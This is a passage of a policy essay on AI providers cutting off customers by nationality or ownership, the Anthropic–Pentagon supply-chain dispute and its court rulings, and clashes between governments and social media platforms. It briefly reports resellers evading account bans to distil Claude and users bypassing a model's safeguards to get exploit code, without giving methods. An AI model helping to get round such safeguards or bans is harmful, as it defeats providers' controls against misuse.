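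Outsiders can't inspect those logs, but other companies have described similar behaviour. Google reported attempts to copy Gemini, and in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. Each of these companies competes with the labs it accuses or has invested in a company that does.

Anthropic accuses the labs of using false accounts to copy its model, and also objects that they were in a region it does not serve. The first objection would apply equally to a lab in Paris. The copying technique, distillation, is common, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies legitimately use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. It isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. The regional rule lets Anthropic close a Chinese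 lab's account without first proving why the lab wanted the model's outputs.

#### How access continued

The labs reached Claude through resellers, which spread the labs' requests across many accounts and other companies' clouds. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' traffic with that of unrelated customers. Anthropic says a new account replaced each one it banned. The company shares technical information with cloud companies and other AI labs, and has tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up programmes that fraudulent users exploited most.

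Even a few thousand answers from a blocked model can be useful for training another. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI had released o1 two months after it began blocking Chinese traffic. The block did not keep o1's answers out of a Chinese training set, though the researchers may have obtained them with permission, for example through Microsoft's cloud, or from someone else's collection.

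According to a former Alibaba engineer quoted by Reuters, distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used again and again. This is a problem for any exclusion, because customers who are later banned keep the answers they already have. But Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work in China.

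#### Washington's accusations and Beijing's answer

The US government has taken up the companies' complaint. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused actors "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, and the Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

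The advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The published counts measure how much the labs took, not how much it improved their models, so they don't support such a strong claim. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

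Chinese officials have denied the accusations and also defended distillation. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, they told American officials that it was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official, and China's internet regulator did not respond to Reuters.

That same month China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Even if this is true, the two cases may not be equivalent, because DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that expressly permits distillation. An American company could therefore train on R1's answers without using false accounts or breaking DeepSeek's terms.

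### The withdrawal order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an order that made access depend on nationality. The order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter four days later. As the *Harvard Law Review* essay explains, it was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. It cited a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, including civilians in countries such as Canada.

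Harvard Law Review also questions whether answering a prompt counts as exporting anything. American rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But Claude's users never receive its weights or code, and the Commerce Department had classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The essay predicts that the department will argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release. That argument would use a few labs' conduct to justify excluding every foreigner. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers remote use, since the House of Representatives thought it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to such use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

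#### Who lost access

Americans lost access along with everyone else after an order meant to protect American security. Automated jobs stopped halfway, and companies hurried to install rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) lists foreign employees of American companies and cybersecurity specialists at international partners among the people the order targeted. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. Rozenshtein warned that controls on the model itself could keep out foreign researchers at Anthropic who were needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

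Nationality also affected how quickly customers regained access. Selected American organisations got Mythos 5 back four days before the government lifted the controls. On the day it lifted them, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore the model to its other partners, including the foreign ones.

#### Why the government acted

Accounts of the cause conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. He said this made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the partner's report mostly involved routine defensive work. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The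 Council on Foreign Relations mentions a different explanation, that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.

Anthropic chose the comparison and had an interest in the result. But if its tests are right, barring foreigners from Fable did little to keep this particular ability from them, because they could get it from a Chinese model.

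The dispute ended in a settlement. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to new models. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the order was not based on any dedicated law for stopping AI systems. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that by October the administration had a framework for vetting new models but had not released it. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A friendly government may therefore be unable to find out whether its nationality will count against it next time.

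### The case for and against status rules

A provider that applies status rules doesn't have to find out what a customer is doing. This matters most when the provider can't see the customer's data, as Microsoft couldn't see the recordings in its own data centre. A company can check a register to see who owns a customer without opening the customer's files. It also doesn't have to accuse the customer of anything, which avoids a dispute over evidence like the one Paragon had with Italy.

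Another advantage is that a rule based on identity can apply before the customer has done anything. Under a conduct rule, the customer may already have the 5,000 answers it wanted by the time it is cut off. Anthropic's worry about legal compulsion is also about the future, since a subsidiary's government could demand its data even after the subsidiary had behaved perfectly for years.

There is some evidence that American models help China's armed forces. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). But this supports excluding military institutions much more directly than excluding a Munich robot maker with a Shanghai shareholder. Justifying the wider rule would require evidence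 that ordinary Chinese-owned companies pass on what they obtain, and in its announcement, Anthropic cites only the possibility that a government could legally force them to.

Status rules are easier to evade than is usually argued, because customers can hide their identity, even though hiding their conduct gains them nothing. The resellers' customers did this on a large scale, while a subsidiary that gave its true owner would lose its account. The rule therefore most affects companies that tell the truth, which are probably also the least likely to be dangerous. The test can also be hard to apply. Ownership can depend on how the provider calculates it, and in June Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality.

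Nobody has published a count of how many excluded customers had done anything wrong, but the cases suggest that many had not. Nayara's office staff, foreign cybersecurity teams and engineers with automated jobs running on Fable all lost a service without being accused of misusing it, and they could do nothing to earn it back. A customer banned for its conduct can promise to change, and the threat of a ban may deter others from misconduct, but a rule against Russian shareholders gives a company's employees no reason to behave better.

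The role of self-interest is harder to judge. Anthropic says its ownership rule serves "US and allied strategic interests", but the rule also hampers competitors. The company expected to lose substantial revenue, which counts against a purely commercial motive, though a lab might sensibly accept that loss to slow a rival. Sanctions aren't neutral either, because they follow the foreign policy of whoever imposes them. The same procedure that cut off Russian companies after an invasion was also applied to a prosecutor whose court had sought the arrest of an American ally.

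A provider could treat status only as a reason to look harder at a customer. It could ask a Chinese-owned company who will use the model and for what, limit how much output the company can collect, and refuse access only if the answers are poor or the use doesn't match them. That would spare more innocent customers, but it would cost more and still miss anyone who lied about their owner. Someone would also have to check what the customer was doing, which status rules make unnecessary.

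## The Pentagon dispute in the court record

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government cut off the provider. Anthropic had supplied Claude to the Defense Department on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system kills without a human deciding each attack. When the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, the company refused, but it kept serving the department and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred the company from federal work and called it a risk to national security.

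Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. The lawsuits made public many of the emails, memos and sworn statements behind the dispute. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the two cases, described them in detail in her August 2026 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government did not contest most of the facts she relied on, though several come from Anthropic executives.

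### From a contract to an ultimatum

Relations were good until late 2025. The department's counterintelligence agency had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the department's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Both limits applied the whole time. Before March 2026, nobody at the department had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic.

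The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law could not settle his objection.

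On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in all the department's contracts for AI services. Michael was now negotiating under a rule that allowed no exception for Anthropic.

Six days before the memorandum, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about the part Anthropic's technology had played. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later appeals ruling at length, notes that Michael took the episode as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. The record doesn't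 show whether the executive who raised the matter was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to its technology being used in the operation.

Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and gave the New York Times an interview on the subject. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

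Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from work with the department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might declare Anthropic essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing private industry, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

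Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, since a company can hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it. But they could be consistent. A supplier's restrictions matter more when the military depends on its tool, so a defence secretary might want either to remove the restrictions or to end the dependence. Still, the designation implied a risk of sabotage, and Anthropic being an inconvenient supplier is no reason to suspect it of that.

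### The orders of 27 February

Amodei announced his refusal on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access Hegseth wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military to do any business with it.

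*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reproduces an earlier ruling in which Lin gave examples of how far these orders went. The National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude could not have worked for the military.

Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform for federal agencies, and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

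The formal grounds came afterwards. Michael's four-page risk assessment is dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. They covered every Anthropic product and affiliate, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted in a client briefing. The department's chief information officer gave officials 180 days to remove the products from its systems.

Negotiations had continued, however. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei comments on a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. The two sides did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March.

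### The government's argument

The government's best argument is that commanders plan around their tools, so they need to know that a tool will work for anything they may lawfully do. A supplier that keeps some control over lawful uses might object in the middle of an operation, or train the next version to refuse. Even a limit that the supplier can't enforce could delay an officer if lawyers first had to decide whether a strike counted as autonomous.

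Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends this position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the maker of a critical system keeps control over lawful uses.

Hegseth also argued on democratic grounds that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should direct the armed forces. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, emphasized trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and described Anthropic's posture as increasingly hostile. A supplier that has set two limits may set a third after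 the military has come to rely on its product.

All of this is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government can drop a vendor using its ordinary procurement powers and doesn't need extraordinary ones. The government replied in court that cancelling its own contract would leave Claude inside products it buys from other contractors. That is a real difficulty, since the Pentagon got Claude largely through other companies. But Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to handle risky subcontractors.

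Anthropic answered that it had stated its limits openly, in a contract the department had accepted for two years, and had never tried to block an operation. It described its two exceptions as judgements about how its models behave and where they fail, and denied second-guessing how the department conducts operations. That description is only partly accurate. The worry about unreliable weapons is technical, and better models might remove it, but Anthropic also told the department that giving up the limits would betray the company's purpose.

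### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws that sound alike, and Congress assigned challenges under each to a different court. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2011. According to Lawfare, it did so after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified Pentagon networks. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

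| | The 2011 law | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "manipulate" it |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August 2026 | Lost 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

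Lin suspended the orders and the 2011-law designation on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, so that one stayed in force. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

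In August Lin made her decision final. She held that the orders and the designation under the 2011 law were unlawful retaliation for speech, that the government had denied Anthropic due process, and that Hegseth had acted outside the statute. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means.

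MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government promptly told the appeals court Lin's ruling did not affect the other designation, because the two designations were separate actions under different laws. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

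#### Whether open limits can be a supply-chain risk

Lin read the 2011 law as aimed at covert acts such as hacking and planting malicious code. She reasoned that negotiating openly over terms, even stubbornly, is not such an act. In her March ruling, she had noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

The appeals court was applying broader wording. Katsas held that a developer can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On his reading, a company that shapes its model not to perform certain tasks may be denying the military part of the product's function.

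The two courts also disagreed about Anthropic's technical ability to interfere. In Judge Lin's court, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running copy of Claude and argued instead that the company might secretly alter the next model. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new model, after its own tests, and that many other defence software suppliers could also hide something in an update.

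Katsas's conclusion didn't depend on a hidden switch. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, and the department, he wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He was right that the military will want new models and that whoever trains them has influence over what they do. Testing reduces this risk but can't rule it out, since nobody can test every situation a war might produce. But his argument applies to every AI developer. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao both stressed how opaque and unpredictable these systems are, and Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Claude's rivals are black boxes too. Anthropic differed from other developers because it had refused to accept the contract term and had lost the department's trust.

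Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it as covering only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Bot Mutiny quotes her conclusion that Congress did not intend the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on the use of its product. The Clearinghouse's summary of the case wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic fell within the definition.

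Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats. The plain phrase "any person" supports Katsas's reading, and Congress evidently chose wider language in 2018 than in 2011. But the list also contains "maliciously", which suggests that motive sometimes matters.

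Outsiders filed many friend-of-the-court (amicus) briefs in the appeal, nearly all supporting Anthropic. The filers included employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians. The court accepted only one brief supporting the government, from Thayer. The imbalance is weak evidence of who was right on the law, and some of Anthropic's supporters had their own interests at stake, such as trade associations representing contractors who fear the same treatment.

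The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* acknowledged that the department has substantial power over supply-chain risks, but pointed out that Congress had defined those risks in technical terms and preferred reducing a risk to banning a supplier. Congress had even ruled out treating foreign ownership alone as proof of risk. By that standard, a disagreement over contract terms looks like weak evidence of one. Katsas, however, thought that once Hegseth had identified a risk, he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay of examining each contractor's every use of Claude.

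#### Whether the government punished speech

The two rulings conflict over the government's motive, and the different statutes can't explain that conflict. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects the company's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded Claude because Anthropic refused a contract term.

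Michael's memo supports both explanations. He wrote that the risk first rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the department more than the law does. It rose again when the company asked for an approval role in operations, he wrote, and further when it began behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The timing doesn't show which explanation is right either, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism.

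Lin had more evidence of a motive to punish than the D.C. Circuit, which was reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law. She was reviewing the two social media posts, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and attitude. She also relied on an admission by the government's lawyers, who argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the term, so its refusal can't fully explain the designation.

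Anthropic would probably have lost its Pentagon work over the refusal alone, since Hegseth had already ordered that every contract include the term. The publicity better explains why the government's response extended to civilian agencies and to private companies' unrelated business. At a hearing, the government's lawyer declined to give a yes or no answer when asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

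#### Whether Anthropic should have had a hearing first

Hegseth gave Anthropic no chance to answer the case against it before he acted, and the company learned the factual basis for his action only after it sued. Lin thought this mattered because Michael's memo rested on a mistake about the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected. Pentagon rules also required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

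Lin cited a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August in favour of Hesai, a Chinese laser-sensor maker that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held that the government must show such a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before applying the label, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

In Anthropic's own case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the department needed to move quickly. It also considered any error harmless because the department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. This is a fair point about the result, since another hearing before Hegseth would almost certainly have gone the same way, but it is less convincing as a defence of the procedure. Hegseth had ended his February post "This decision is final", and he had allowed the supposedly urgent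 threat to stay in service for up to six months.

#### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the court denies most such requests.

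The California case may also continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies can buy it again, and contractors can use it in their other business.

### A rival contract, a wanted model and the cost to Anthropic

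OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February orders. The company agreed to allow all lawful uses, but said the contract also reflected limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that the wording was strong enough, and within days OpenAI revised it to rule out the deliberate surveillance of Americans more explicitly.

In a memo to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". His company had just lost the business, which gave him an obvious interest in thinking so. If the layer works, though, OpenAI may have more practical control over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic ever had, since Anthropic's limits existed only on paper. The government would then have replaced a supplier that could not interfere with its systems with one that could, which fits poorly with its stated fear.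 The agreement also suggests that the Pentagon could accept some written limits, at least where a supplier tied them to existing law.

The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials, the company announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration at the White House. According to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA, which had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services only weeks before, started using Mythos at around this time. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so part of the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk was apparently installing the company's most powerful model. Lin treated this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. A defender of the designation could answer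 that testing a model's ability to find software flaws is different from relying on it in battle, but the government did not give Lin that explanation.

The commercial damage is harder to establish. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the orders. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic forecast that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would cut its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It made these forecasts for a lawsuit in which it had to show harm.

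The government pointed to reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave them little weight because her March order had already suspended the measures before her. That is reasonable for the wider boycott, but the designation under the 2018 law stayed in force that spring and summer, so the growth suggests that Anthropic could survive a ban confined to Pentagon work.

Government lawyers had also retreated from the boycott by then. They told Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon and, under a general licence, could even use it to write software for a defence system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, yet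 he never withdrew the order. A cautious contractor reading his post in March might well have dropped Claude anyway.

### How much leverage Anthropic had

Anthropic had some bargaining power because its product was good. The department negotiated for months, considered compelling the company to sell, and needed a long transition after deciding to leave. Michael kept trying to close a deal after declaring the company a threat. Anthropic's bargaining power did not come from an ability to switch anything off, and the company never withheld a new model.

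The government could put far more at risk than its own purchases. The 2025 agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. If "multiple billions" means at least two, Anthropic expected the full measures to cost it about twenty times that amount in 2026 alone. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can take its business elsewhere, as any customer can, but it can also frighten away the supplier's other customers, and it may not need a valid legal order to do that.

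Anthropic's strongest protection was a court that acted quickly. Lin suspended the orders 17 days after the company sued, before most of the forecast losses could occur. A start-up with little cash might not have lasted that long or been able to afford two lawsuits at once. A foreign provider would have had fewer legal protections, since Lin noted that most of the hostile suppliers Congress had in mind have no right to due process.

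It is unclear how much the refusal helped the people the two limits were meant to protect. Lin's account does not show that the Pentagon planned to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing, and the department had other suppliers for whatever it did plan. Anthropic kept Claude out of those uses and forced a public argument about them, which led OpenAI to tighten its contract.

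CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the appeals ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Henderson warned that whichever company takes over Anthropic's work will have to accept the defense secretary's terms or risk the same designation. A company can avoid that choice by never selling to the Pentagon, but if it sells first and objects later, it risks a designation that could cost it much more than the contract.

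## How states have answered

Governments without the Pentagon's buying power can still block a provider's service in their countries or expel its staff. Social media companies faced both responses well before AI companies began banning state-linked users.

### Uganda and Facebook

On 8 January 2021, six days before Uganda's presidential election, Facebook removed 220 user accounts, 139 Instagram profiles, 59 groups and 32 pages that promoted President Yoweri Museveni. DFRLab, a research group that tracks online disinformation, had prompted the takedown. Its *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021) connects at least five of the profiles to a department of the information technology ministry. The government's media centre confirmed that some of the accounts belonged to government employees. Facebook may also have removed one page by mistake, since an opposition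 member of parliament apparently ran it herself and it didn't campaign for Museveni.

On 12 January the government blocked Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp, and Museveni accused the companies of treating his side unfairly. A five-day shutdown of the whole internet followed. According to Freedom House, which monitors political freedoms, the government also blocked about a hundred tools for getting around the restrictions. It unblocked most sites after a month but not Facebook, which had more than 3.2 million users in Uganda, according to Kampala Post's *Government Restores Internet, Social Media Services* (2021).

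Estimates of the economic damage range from $51.5 million, in Quartz (2021), to $109.7 million, in Techweez (2026). Both cover the January disruption, when Ugandans lost access to far more than Facebook, so neither shows what the long Facebook block cost. A clothes seller told Informer East Africa that he could no longer easily reach customers on Facebook. According to the same article, Facebook's figure on Statcounter, a web traffic service, fell from 58 percent in August 2020 to 6 percent a year later. That drop probably exaggerates how many people gave up Facebook, because Statcounter measures shares of traffic rather than numbers of users, and a Ugandan using a VPN appears to be in another country.

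Unwanted Witness, a digital rights group, asked Uganda's High Court to restore access to all social media. A judge dismissed the case, *Unwanted Witness (U) Ltd v Attorney General*, in October 2022 because a similar challenge to a 2016 shutdown had already failed and because he thought such claims belonged in the Constitutional Court. He cited an Indian ruling that governments may suspend the internet only temporarily, and noted that Uganda's shutdown had lasted less than two weeks. He did not discuss the Facebook block, which was by then in its 22nd month. A lawyers' association had also sued in the East African Court of Justice in March 2021, and RFK Human Rights' *East African Law Society v. AG Uganda* lists that case as pending.

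Facebook refused to restore the deleted accounts, the Daily Monitor reported in 2022. As late as March 2026, a minister said the block would stay until Meta, Facebook's parent company, met the government's conditions, according to The Observer (Uganda). On 12 June, users found that Facebook worked again without a VPN. Pulse Uganda's *Uganda finally unblocks Facebook after 6 years* (2026) reports that one minister welcomed the change but the regulator had not explained it by the next morning. It is therefore unclear whether Meta conceded anything to end the block, which had lasted almost five and a half years.

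### Nigeria and Twitter

Nigeria's government announced a ban on Twitter on 4 June 2021, two days after the company deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari threatened secessionists whom the government blamed for attacks on public buildings. Freedom House (2021) suggests that the government also had older grievances. Protesters against police brutality had organised on Twitter the year before, and the company had just chosen Ghana over Nigeria for its African headquarters.

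The government also threatened to prosecute people who kept using Twitter. The attorney general told CPJ (2021), a press freedom group, that this would deter others. That same month, the court of ECOWAS, a group of West African states, issued an interim order that barred Nigeria from punishing anyone for using the site while a legal challenge was under way. In July 2022 the court ruled that the ban had violated freedom of expression and ordered Nigeria not to block Twitter again, according to *Judgment* by Media Defence, which represented the plaintiffs. The ban had ended six months earlier, so only the interim order could have helped users during the ban.

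The best-known figure for the ban's cost is almost certainly wrong. The Lagos chamber of commerce put it at $26.1 billion, or 6 percent of Nigeria's economy, citing a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks. But African Business (2022) also gives NetBlocks' hourly rate of $251,000. Over the 222 days of the ban, that is about $1.3 billion, a twentieth of the chamber's figure. Even this may be too high because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, many Nigerians carried on through VPNs or moved their trade to Facebook and WhatsApp. Few followed the government to Koo, an Indian rival, where its account had only 73,000 followers.

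Nigeria lifted its ban on Twitter in January 2022 and said the company had met its key conditions, including a local office, according to DW's *Nigeria lifts ban on Twitter after 7 months* (2022). Eight months later, BusinessDay found that Twitter still had no office there. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the negotiations Nigeria described never took place. Peoples Gazette's *Buhari unbanned our platform to save face* (2024) reports this allegation from a shareholder's lawsuit, along with a denial from Lai Mohammed, the minister responsible. Mohammed later told Channels Television that his book reproduces the correspondence. That correspondence could prove that talks took place, but the missing office suggests that Twitter conceded less than the government announced.

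### Cambodia and Meta's Oversight Board

Cambodia got the result it wanted without blocking anything. In a speech streamed on Facebook in January 2023, Prime Minister Hun Sen told opponents who accused his party of stealing votes to choose between the legal system and "a bat". Meta's specialists decided the video broke the company's rules on threats but left it up as newsworthy. Meta then referred the case to its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its content decisions. In *Cambodian prime minister* (2023), published on 29 June, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta had to obey the order but could reject the recommendation.

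Hun Sen deleted his Facebook page, which had about 14 million followers, before Meta had decided whether to suspend it. Niem's *Meta rejects oversight board’s request for Hun Sen Facebook page suspension* reports that he ruled out blocking Facebook but expelled Meta's representatives. On 4 July the government barred the Oversight Board's 22 members from Cambodia.

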